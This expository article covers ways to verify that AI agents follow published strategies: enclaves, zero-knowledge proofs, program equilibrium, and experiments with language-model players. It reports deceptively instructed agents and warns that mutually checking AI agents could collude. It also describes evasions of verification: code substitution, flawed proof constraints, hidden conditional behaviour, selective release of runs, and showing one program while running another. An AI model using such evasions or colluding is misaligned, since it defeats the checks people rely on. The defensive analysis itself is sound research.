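# Proving that an AI agent follows its published strategy: trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs in mechanism design

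## Commitment, and two ways to check it

An AI agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation, its principal, for example by searching, negotiating, bidding or paying. Its policy, called a strategy in game theory, is the rule that fixes what it does in every situation it may meet. A principal can often gain by announcing the policy in advance, provided the other parties believe the announcement. They have good reason to doubt it, because the principal or a hosting company controls the computer the agent runs on and can swap the program, feed it false data or answer in its place. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

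Two technologies can give outsiders some evidence that an agent follows its published strategy. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report which program it is running. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true, such as "this program gave this answer", without revealing anything else. Both come from computer security, while economics studies why anyone would want to bind themselves. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI systems, says that mechanism design and cryptographic verification developed independently, although neither is sufficient alone, and lists the gap between them as an open problem.

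### Why it pays to be bound

Suppose a buyer wants a laptop that is worth 100 to her. Her agent faces a seller who knows this and will make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Once he names the price, a self-interested buyer should accept anything below 100, because even a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The seller can work this out, so he asks for 99.

Now suppose the buyer publishes the policy "accept any offer at or below 70 and reject everything else". If the seller believes her, asking 99 earns him nothing, and his best price is 70 as long as his own cost is below that. The buyer then keeps 30 instead of 1.

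She also misses some deals because of the limit. A seller with a cost of 80 walks away, though both would have gained from a price of 90. The best limit depends on what she knows about costs. If she thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 100, then with a limit of p she gets a deal with probability (p − 40)/60 and gains 100 − p from it, so her expected gain is (p − 40)(100 − p)/60. This is highest at p = 70, where she gets a deal half the time and expects to gain 15.

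The announcement works only if the seller believes it. If he ignores it and asks 90, the buyer would rather pay 90 than go without, so she has a motive to overrule her agent, and he knows that. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a commitment problem, the inability to make credible threats or promises, and distinguishes it from failures caused by missing information. Better information would not help here, because the seller already knows exactly what the laptop is worth to the buyer, which gives him reason to doubt her announcement.

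The buyer needs to make a strategic commitment, binding herself to the policy so that others can rely on it when they choose their own actions. Dafoe and colleagues divide commitment devices into "soft" ones, which penalize breaking the commitment, and "hard" ones, which make breaking it impossible. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from conditional ones, in which the promised action depends on what others do. The buying agent's policy is conditional, since its answer depends on the offer. Conditional commitments are typically harder to construct, but they can do more. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, a player who can commit to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates removes the dilemma. Program equilibrium, in which both players submit programs that can read each other, develops this idea. The familiar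 commitment devices are reputation, delegation to a trusted third party and legal contracts. Dafoe and colleagues add trusted hardware, cryptographic protocols and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as ways to commit without a central authority.

Similar doubts arise about the rules under which agents deal with each other. A mechanism, such as an auction, is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and payments. A platform might ask a buyer for the most she would pay and a seller for the least he would take, and let them trade at the midpoint if her figure is higher. If the seller truthfully reports 50, the buyer pays 75 when she honestly reports 100, but only 55 when she falsely reports 60. The platform's rule therefore lacks incentive compatibility, the property that reporting truthfully is each participant's best choice. It does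 have individual rationality, the property that participants who report honestly are no worse off for taking part, because the price always lies between the two figures. A fixed price of 70 that either side may decline has both properties, but it prevents this buyer from making a mutually beneficial trade with any seller whose cost lies between 70 and 100.

Designers often face bargains of this kind. Dafoe and colleagues note that several impossibility results limit what any mechanism can achieve with self-interested participants. Designers can still make honesty optimal when preferences have the right structure, but this incentive compatibility is a property of the rules as written. If the platform's operator can read the buyer's figure and then enter an inflated cost for the seller, honesty is no longer the buyer's best choice, even if the written rules are incentive compatible.

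### Fixing a value without showing it

Cryptographers use "commitment" more narrowly, to mean a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it and can later be opened in only one way. Commitments are usually built with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone who has the data can compute its hash. Changing one byte gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash.

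Suppose the buyer wants to fix her limit now and disclose it later. If she published only the hash of "70", the seller could find her limit by hashing every whole number from 1 to 100. So she picks a long random number r and publishes c = H(70, r). To open the commitment, she reveals 70 and r, and the seller recomputes the hash to check that it matches c. The scheme is binding if she cannot find a different limit and random number that give the same c. It is hiding if c gives the seller no usable information about the limit before she opens it.

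None of this restricts what she does. She has committed cryptographically to the number 70 but can still pay 90 or never open the commitment. She can connect the two senses of commitment by publishing a cryptographic commitment to her agent's program, then accompanying each decision with evidence that the program produced it. Cryptography alone cannot enforce this, so the seller, or a contract that holds the money, must refuse to honour any decision that arrives without the evidence.

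### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard formal setting. A prover and a verifier both know a public input x. The prover also holds a private witness w and claims that the pair (x, w) satisfies a relation R, which a computer could check quickly if it had both parts. A proof system for R needs three properties:

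- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, with overwhelming probability.
- Soundness: a cheating prover cannot get a false statement accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The formal test is a simulator, an efficient algorithm that never sees w and yet produces transcripts that the verifier cannot tell from real ones. If he could have generated the whole conversation himself, he cannot have learned w from it.

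For agents, the relation of interest concerns the running of a program. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, an identity system for AI agents, write it with two conditions:

P(x_public, x_private) = y, and P matches the published commitment.

Here P is the program and y is its output. The input has a public part, which everyone sees, and a private part, which only the prover sees. In the laptop case, the public input is an offer of 68 and the output is "accept". The private input could be the buyer's account balance, since the program has to make sure she can pay. Without a private input, the proof would add little, because a seller who had the program and all its inputs could rerun such a short rule himself.

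To produce a proof, software first translates the program into arithmetic. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), a security design for AI agents, illustrates this with a rule about access to data: a clearance level must lie between 1 and 4, and clearance minus classification must be at least zero. The buyer's rule becomes "70 minus the offer is at least zero". Proof systems calculate modulo a large prime number, however, where nothing is negative and "at least zero" has no direct meaning. A common remedy is to write the difference in binary:

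70 − offer = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 64b₆, with bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every i.

The second condition forces each b to be 0 or 1. For an offer of 68, the difference is 2, and setting b₁ to 1 and the rest to 0 solves the equations. For an offer of 90, the difference is −20, which wraps round to a number too large for seven binary digits, so there is no solution for the prover to base a proof on. Lin and colleagues use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which derives such constraints automatically from an ordinary program and a record of each step the program took.

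Succinct proofs are short, and checking one takes far less work than redoing the computation. In one kind, the zk-SNARK, the prover issues a single string that anybody can verify without exchanging messages with the prover. Producing the string takes the most work. On a machine with an Apple M1 chip, Lin and colleagues ran a small program that compares a face with a stored template. The program took 9 milliseconds to run, and the proof took 15 seconds to produce and 14 milliseconds to check.

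### What an enclave attests

An attestation is a statement, signed with a key that traces back to the chip maker, that a program with a given measurement is running in a genuine TEE. The measurement is a hash of the code and configuration loaded at the start. The details differ between chip makers, but the outline is much the same. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, describes AMD's design, which isolates a whole virtual machine. The adversary is the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines.

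The hypervisor passes the initial memory, page by page, to a separate security processor on the chip, which measures each page as it is loaded. For each page, the security processor hashes a record containing the previous hash, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. The final hash therefore depends on every measured byte and on the loading order. It normally covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel and initial files, the kernel's settings and the CPU's starting state. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later, such as files from a disk or code from the network, so the buyer has to place her agent inside the measured part or have the measured part check the agent's hash before starting it.

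Once running, the program can request a report from the security processor, supplying 64 bytes of arbitrary data. The processor adds the measurement, the launch settings and the firmware version, then signs the report with a key that it derives from the firmware version and secrets fused into that chip.

The seller fetches the certificates for the chip and follows the signatures from AMD's root key, of which he should keep his own copy, to an intermediate key, then to the chip's key, and finally to the report. He also checks for revoked certificates. These steps establish only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, so he must also compare the measurement with the value he expects, confirm that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough, and inspect the 64 bytes. To know which measurement to expect, he or someone he trusts must build the program from its source and get exactly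 the same bytes. A timestamp that the compiler leaves in a file is enough to prevent a match.

The 64-byte field ties the report to a particular exchange. The seller sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the program puts a hash of the nonce, the offer of 68 and the answer "accept" in the field. A report from last week would not match, because its hash would have been made with a different nonce. Alternatively, the program can generate a signing key inside the enclave and put a hash of the public key in the report. Its signature on each offer and answer then gives the same assurance without a new report every time.

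### Whom the seller has to trust

With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller relies on the hardness of certain mathematical problems and on the competence of whoever wrote the proof software and the constraints. Some proof systems also need public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. *The Aegis Protocol* uses Halo2 partly because it needs no such setup, though the paper leaves formal proofs about the protocol's own circuits out of scope. Soundness does not depend on the prover's hardware, so even if the buyer owns the machine and opens it up to probe it, a false statement will not pass.

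An enclave requires a different kind of trust. According to Asad and colleagues, a user must assume that AMD has put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps the root keys safe, ships firmware without exploitable flaws and runs an honest certificate service. These assumptions have failed before. On one generation of chips, researchers extracted the secret needed to forge reports. A user must also trust whoever physically holds the machine not to tamper with it, for example by placing a device on the memory bus. In a cloud, the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, so the user must trust it not to tamper with the machine, even though the enclave is designed to protect against the hypervisor. If the enclave is in the buyer's office, the seller must trust the buyer not to break it, though the buyer would profit from doing so. A data centre whose operator has no stake in the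 price is a better place for the enclave.

In return, the enclave runs at nearly full speed. Grigor and colleagues put the running time of a local TEE at roughly 1 to 1.3 times that of ordinary execution, compared with 100 to 10,000 times for cryptographic proofs, which they considered prohibitive for large language models. An attestation can also show the seller which program is loaded before he names a price. A proof of execution exists only after the run, so until then he has to rely on the published commitment and on the rule that unproven answers do not count.

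### Six checks on the buying agent

The seller has good reason to believe the limit of 70 only if the program he expects ran faithfully and on true inputs. That program must also have been the only agent able to act for the buyer, and its result must not have been picked from several runs. Finally, the policy must mean what the seller thinks it means. Any of these conditions can fail even if the others hold.

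Both tools are best at checking which program ran. Ordinary digital signatures do not check this. If the agent signs its messages with a key, the buyer can give the same key to a program with a limit of 95, and the signatures will still verify. Lin and colleagues call this attack code substitution. A measurement or a program commitment exposes the swap, but only to a seller who compares it with the right value. A seller who only confirms AMD's signature learns that some program is running in an enclave, but not which one.

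A measurement doesn't prove that the program ran faithfully. It describes the program at launch, so if an attacker later exploits a bug, perhaps through a malformed offer, every new report still carries the old measurement. A zero-knowledge proof is also unreliable if its equations omit a necessary condition. If the programmer had forgotten bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 in the equations above, a prover could set b₀ to the enormous number that stands for −20 and prove that 90 is at or below 70. A signed permission doesn't show what happened during the run either. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) explicitly distinguishes evidence that a policy allowed a request from evidence of the action that an agent then took.

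Suppose next that the right program runs correctly, but the buyer has just heard of a rival who sells the same laptop for 60 and wants to avoid accepting an offer of 68. She gives the agent an account balance of zero, and it correctly refuses the offer. The execution relation permits this because it requires only that some private input leads to the output. The seller can compare a public input with his own offer, but he cannot see the balance. Lin and colleagues propose to fetch such data over a secured web connection and to verify the server's certificate, the session keys and the integrity of the reply inside the proof, which shows that the balance came from the bank. The scheme still depends on the bank's figure being correct. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar dependence in its own scheme as a "committed-value assumption", meaning that the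 proof concerns the value somebody committed to, whether or not that value was true.

The buyer can also bypass the agent. For example, it could refuse an offer of 85, and she could then buy the laptop at that price from another account. A seller who expects this will wait for her to come back, so the limit gives her no bargaining advantage even though every attestation was accurate. The remedy is to control the means of acting, such as accounts and credentials. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, relies on "Effector-exclusive credentialing" to make its record complete, meaning that only the component that carries out actions holds the credentials. Lin and colleagues tie each agent to a verified legal identity, which makes spare identities harder to obtain. Neither approach would stop the buyer from asking someone else to buy the laptop for her.

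The buyer can choose which of the agent's runs the seller sees. Suppose the agent accepts a price of 68 on Monday. The buyer can hold the message back until Wednesday, then release it unless a cheaper quote has arrived, in which case she blames a power cut. If the policy were randomized, she could run the agent twenty times and show the seller the run she liked. Grigor and colleagues concede that in their framework a host can still select which outputs to reveal, and can replay old proofs, for which they suggest timestamps or public sources of randomness. A nonce from the seller also prevents replay. Lin and colleagues have every proof in a conversation verify the one before it, so that nobody can reorder or drop a step in the middle, but the buyer can still abandon the chain and start another. An enclave has the same weakness, since the hypervisor can switch it off at any moment. Only a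 penalty for silence, such as a deposit that she forfeits if no valid answer arrives by a deadline, gives her a reason to let the first run stand.

Finally, a program can comply with the published sentence, "accept any offer at or below 70", and also accept anything up to 90 after six in the evening. Its measurement matches and it runs faithfully on true inputs, but a seller who has read only the sentence doesn't know that he could get a higher price by waiting until six. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion", and a program commitment has the same limit. A proof of execution covers one input at a time, whereas a policy is a claim about all of them, so proof that the agent accepted 68 gives the seller no information about how it would have answered 75. If the code is public, he can read it or pay someone who can. If the code is secret, he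 needs a proof about the program's answer to every possible offer, which is harder to produce than a proof that a single run was correct.

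## Two programs in a prisoner's dilemma

An agent can read another agent's published code and choose its action based on what it finds. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what two players can achieve when each submits a program that receives the other's source code before acting.

Suppose the buyer and the seller have agreed on a price. Each agent must now send its side of the bargain, money or laptop, without seeing whether the other has sent anything. To send is to cooperate and to keep is to defect. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, are:

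| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other side does, so players who simply choose actions both defect and get 1 each. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that an unconditional promise by one side doesn't help. If the buyer binds herself to cooperate, the seller keeps the laptop and gets 3. A player who cooperates with probability p against one who cooperates with probability q expects 1 + 2q − p, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

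### "Cooperate if your code equals mine"

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program matches its own text character for character, and otherwise it defects. When both players submit it, each gets 2. If the seller switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the buyer's program defects. The seller then gets 1 if his new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) states that a deviator can earn at most the payoff of mutual defection, which is less than that of mutual cooperation. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on the better one.

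Tennenholtz also proved that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible, meaning that some choice of probabilities produces it, and individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least what he could secure against the worst the other can do. His programs needed no loops, according to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, which extends the result to general programs whose running time reduces the payoff.

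In the dilemma above, a player can always guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. By the formula, both players get at least 1 whenever neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. For example, both could submit the same program, which has the buyer always cooperate and the seller toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate, and which defects if the two files differ. The buyer's expected payoff is then 1, no more than without a deal, and the seller's is 2.5. The theorem gives no reason to expect the fair outcome rather than this one, and a player who commits first may be able to insist on the lopsided one, much as bidders who commit by smart contract can harm a seller.

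Under exact matching, an extra space or a renamed variable makes two cooperative programs defect against each other, so the players must agree on one text beforehand. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". Enclaves that compare measurements have the same problem, because a measurement is a hash of the code. It would be better to compare what the programs do, but no procedure can do this for every possible program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), traces this limit to Rice's theorem.

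### Programs that prove things about each other

A program can instead look for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one such program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k symbols and cooperates if it finds one showing that the opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. Because the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot. If the opponent always defects, for example, no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects too.

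Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does. Let P be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". One can prove from the code that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true, because the program searches for that proof and cooperates if it finds it. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate. Critch and his coauthors showed that this still works when the length of proofs is limited, provided the limit is large enough.

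The behavior of such code can be hard to guess from reading it. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. This sounds more generous than DupocBot, but two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, by the same argument with defection in place of cooperation. Critch and his coauthors left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their proof system. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two words swapped, so the programs must take opposite actions when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

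Duclaux and colleagues checked such results in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes a design in which a small trusted kernel checks proofs that may come from an untrusted source. This mattered because language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. The proofs establish what the programs would do without running them, because running them would require a search through all proofs of length k, which is finite but impractical. Some pairings remain undecided. If an opponent cooperates only because its own search failed, DupocBot needs a proof of that failure, and nobody knows whether a short enough one exists.

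### Programs that run each other

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids logic. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this program and copies the opponent's move. When the opponent is a copy, each simulation starts another until one cooperates immediately, on average after 1/ε runs. Each enclosing copy then cooperates too, and so do both players. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

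The payoff formula shows why the opponent should cooperate. If it cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent expects

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

For any ε below one half, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, so full cooperation is the best reply. With ε at 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.2 and one that always cooperates gets 2. The program loses a little against the defector, expecting only 0.9. In return, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note, programs that work by simulation treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so renaming a variable in an opponent's code does no harm.

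### The code shown and the code that acts

The game assumes that the code a player shows is the code that acts for him, and all these programs rely on that assumption. Suppose the seller shows the matching program but runs one that defects. The buyer's program finds identical text and cooperates, and the seller gets 3. The buyer can do the same to him, so both defect. DupocBot would fare no better, because its proof, though correct, would be about a program that the other player isn't running.

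Duclaux and colleagues prove this in general. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program he submits and any action he might want, another program plays that action and looks the same to his opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which nobody randomizes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. If a player's program does not play his best response to his opponent's action, he can swap in a lookalike that does. His opponent's program cannot detect the swap, so it responds as before. The player gains, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

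Critch and his coauthors argue that transparency is a less exotic assumption than it seems. Players who reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game must somehow have become convinced of what the other will do, and the same process might reveal enough of their inner workings to support cooperation. But expecting cooperation requires more evidence than expecting defection. The buyer can expect the seller to defect without inspecting him, since defecting is in his interest, but to expect him to cooperate, she needs to see that something prevents him from defecting.

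An imperfect check may not be enough. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) analyses a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the move imperfectly, and finds that even slight noise removes the leader's advantage. A follower who is sure what the leader will do attributes any surprising observation to noise, so the leader can deviate without consequence. A program, however, can commit in advance to responding to the signal.

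Duclaux and colleagues tested this with a library of eight programs, in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each program received an imprecise signal of its opponent's identity and cooperated if it thought the opponent was sufficiently likely to be one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the signal removed 48% of the uncertainty about the opponent's program. With a required probability of 0.5, a signal based on behaviour had to remove only 14%, and with a required probability of 1 it had to remove all of it. They consider this cooperation dangerous because AI agents that are supposed to check on one another could use it to collude. The thresholds probably make weak checks look more effective than they are, since a player could deviate only to another of the eight programs, while a real cheat would write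 a program designed to look like a cooperator.

### Three ways to tie the action to the code

Each player could run a program in their own enclave and publish its source. Once the programs have checked each other's attestations against the published source, each applies its policy to the other's code and signs the resulting action with a key generated in its enclave. An escrow service holds the money and the laptop and honours only actions signed with those keys. Under Tennenholtz's rule, a program only needs to compare the other program's measurement, which is a hash, with its own. It can't contain its own hash, because writing the hash into the file would change the hash, but it can request a report on itself and read the hash there.

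Under this arrangement, a player can still interrupt his own machine. Suppose both programs sign "cooperate", but the seller holds back his program's message. If the escrow service treats the missing message as defection and still releases the buyer's money, the seller gets 3. The service must instead cancel the exchange for both players, which leaves the seller with 1 and gives him a reason to let the message through.

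Both programs could also run inside one enclave, much as a shared device executes both files in Tennenholtz's model. A small host program accepts the two submissions, gives each the text of the other and runs them. The code each program reads is therefore the code that the host runs. The host signs the pair of actions as a single message, so neither player can release one without the other. The players can also keep their code secret from each other, which is useful when the programs negotiate inside an enclave. But both players must trust the same chip and whoever holds it. The host must also keep the programs apart, because a bug that let one overwrite the other would let one player determine the outcome.

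With proofs of execution, the players need no special hardware. Each publishes a cryptographic commitment to a program, receives the other's code, and submits an action with a proof that the committed program produces it when given that code. Exact matching takes little computation to prove, because the program only compares two hashes. A program that simulates its opponent or searches for proofs takes much more, because proving a computation takes so much longer than running it. A player also needs the opponent's code to run his own program on it, so the code can't stay secret from him. Random choices again need a public source, or a player could rerun Oesterheld's program against a defector until it defected.

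Proofs are practical to compute for two short programs that compare files, and they require the least trust. A single enclave works better for programs that must analyze each other at length or keep information secret, provided that neither player controls the machine.

### Private information, disclosed on conditions

So far both players have known all the payoffs, but in most bargains they don't. Programs that can read each other's code may still fail to trade because neither knows the other's costs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds a device that lets an agent reveal private information only if the other agent's commitments meet its conditions.

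In the laptop sale, the buyer's value is 100 and the seller's cost is somewhere between 40 and 100. Under her fixed limit of 70, she expected to gain 15 and he expected to gain 7.5, and they missed half of the worthwhile trades. If he told her that his cost was 80, she would set her limit at 81. Suppose instead that her program commits her to paying the midpoint between his cost and 100, and to refusing a seller who discloses nothing. His program reveals his cost of 80 only after verifying that commitment, and they trade at 90. They now trade at every cost below 100. Her expected gain is still 15, his rises to 15, and he does at least as well as under the limit of 70, whatever his cost.

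This requires evidence from both sides. The seller's program must verify that the buyer's program will pay the midpoint and will not reveal the seller's cost to the buyer before the deal is closed. The buyer's program must verify the cost itself, for example from a wholesaler's signed invoice. Otherwise the seller could give his own program a false cost of 98 and receive 99. Verifying the cost prevents the lies that spoiled the platform's midpoint rule.

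DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a theorem related to Tennenholtz's, giving sufficient conditions for players to reach ex post efficient outcomes without a mediator. Even someone who knew all the private information could not improve such an outcome for one player without hurting another. They also show how programs could implement the device, in equilibria where a player can expect to gain at most a small amount by switching programs, given their beliefs about what the others know. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that agents would have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible. A shared enclave could keep the strategies and code secret, but the agents would still need a common format for their promises.

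### A machine-checked handshake

Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, proposes a commitment device for agents that can't read each other's code, as is usual with language models. The ICML 2026 listing has only an abstract. The game is the stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate if the others do, but defecting is safer if they might not. Every agent attests either "cooperate" or "defect" to a wrapper, software that stands between the agents and the game and binds them to what they attested. Ondras reports a proof in Lean that attesting "cooperate" is then never worse than attesting "defect" and sometimes better, and that mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. The result covers two or more players, whose payoffs may differ.

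One rule with this effect would make every agent defect unless all of them had attested "cooperate". An agent then risks nothing by attesting "cooperate", because it never ends up cooperating alone.

The proof assumes that attestations are truthful. Ondras states this in the Lean code as a condition on an oracle, the component that reports what agents have attested. The code includes one example that satisfies the condition and another that violates it, which shows that the condition can be met but does not hold automatically. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, another ICML listing about the same theorem, describes the assumption as an external attestation that faithfully reflects intent. It also reports that all 56 declarations in the code rest only on Lean's standard axioms. Ondras only sketches how a TEE or digital credentials might supply a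 truthful oracle.

Lean has therefore checked the game theory, which is the easier part to get right by hand in a game with two players and two actions. Building the oracle is harder, because no one can determine a language model's intent from a measurement of its weights. Intent matters less if the wrapper carries out the actions, because an agent that attests "cooperate" then has no later chance to defect. In that case, the wrapper must have exclusive control over the means of acting, and the players need evidence that the wrapper is the published program.

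### Language models as players

Language models can read code without a proof system, although not perfectly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library. A model saw a strategy's source code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84.2% with every name replaced by a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

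Cooperation is still possible with an error rate of 12%. Suppose the buyer's agent cooperates with programs that it judges cooperative, and misjudges either kind with probability e. By the payoff formula, a seller gets 2 − 2e from a cooperative program and 1 + 2e from a defecting one, so the seller does better with a cooperative program as long as e is below 25%. At 12%, the payoffs are 1.76 and 1.24. But the strategies in the library were not written to mislead the model, and a seller who wants to cheat will pick the program that the buyer's model is most likely to misjudge. The seller's incentive then depends on the model's error rate on that program, which the benchmark does not measure.

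Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs for each other to read. Each agent used Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, and received one of three instructions: to maximize its payoff, to do so without deception, or to do so with deception where it helped. In each of ten rounds, two agents submitted Python programs that played ten turns of a prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Each agent saw its opponent's last program before writing its next one. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

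Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, though they and the plain maximizers exploited the cooperative agents somewhat. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, the plain maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive types were each stable once established.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than the set-up suggests. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on earlier rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to code. The experiment also guaranteed that the code shown was the code that ran, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this perfect transparency among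 its limitations.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models gain when they can bind themselves. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and each gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has two green chips, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and one who doesn't scores nothing. The players can promise to supply chips for each other's later steps, but they may break those promises.

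Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, and achieved 77% of the highest possible joint score. In another condition, the players first negotiated which squares each would pay for. A separate language model turned the agreement into a structured file, and the game carried out the transfers automatically once both players had accepted the file. A player who lacked the chips for a transfer scored zero. With these contracts, the joint score rose to 89% of the maximum.

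The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with an automatic one. When a judge model instead reread the negotiation at every turn to decide what the players had agreed, the rate fell to 46%. These ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but usually not all the squares the players needed. Players who had them proposed fewer of the extra trades that would have covered the rest, often reasoning that the contract was enough.

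On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Being able to make binding commitments did not make the stronger player more demanding here, perhaps because the models did not recognize what they could have demanded. Most models played each board only once under each condition, and none played against a different model. The contracts bound players to particular transfers rather than to a whole policy, and the game software enforced them. The gain from 77% to 89% therefore estimates the benefit of binding promises when enforcement is free and certain. Between strangers, an enclave or a proof would have to provide that enforcement.

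## A seller who commits to a secret price

In January 1797 Johann Wolfgang von Goethe offered the publisher Vieweg an epic poem, *Hermann and Dorothea*. Goethe would write his price in a sealed note and leave it with an intermediary, Counsel Böttiger, before Vieweg made an offer. If the offer was below that price, Goethe would take back the note unopened and end the negotiation. Otherwise Vieweg would get the poem and pay only the price in the note.

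Moldovanu and Tietzel (1998), in *Goethe's Second-Price Auction*, explain why Vieweg should have offered the most he was willing to pay. His offer decided whether he got the poem but did not affect the price, so offering less could only lose him a poem he would have been glad to buy, and offering more could only make him overpay. Goethe would therefore have learned what his work was worth to a publisher. An open take-it-or-leave-it demand would have earned him as much, but he would have learned only whether Vieweg would pay that much. Moldovanu and Tietzel think Goethe wanted this information, though he left no explanation.

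Böttiger spoiled the plan by advising Vieweg, as a friend, in a letter that he could not bid under 200 Friedrichs d'or, which was exactly the 1,000 talers on the note. Vieweg offered that sum. Goethe, unaware of the leak, accepted it without learning how much more Vieweg would have paid. Moldovanu and Tietzel put the publisher's profit on the first edition at 2,600 talers.

Goethe needed an intermediary because a seller cannot easily commit to a price that nobody else knows. Without one, the seller could wait for the buyer's offer and then claim that his price had been just below it. *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023, revised June 2026) replaces the intermediary with cryptography. The seller keeps the price on his own computer, and the buyer can still check that he fixed it before she made her offer and applied it honestly afterwards.

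### Three messages

Ordinarily, a seller announces the rules of a mechanism, the buyer reports her type (her private information, such as what the item is worth to her), and the seller announces the outcome. The buyer can check beforehand that the rules are incentive compatible and individually rational, and afterwards that the outcome follows from them.

The rules may reveal information the seller would rather keep private, such as his cost. Suppose a seller of laptops thinks a buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the seller's cost is c, his most profitable price is (100 + c)/2. A buyer who knows what the seller believes can therefore infer from a price of 75 that his cost is 50.

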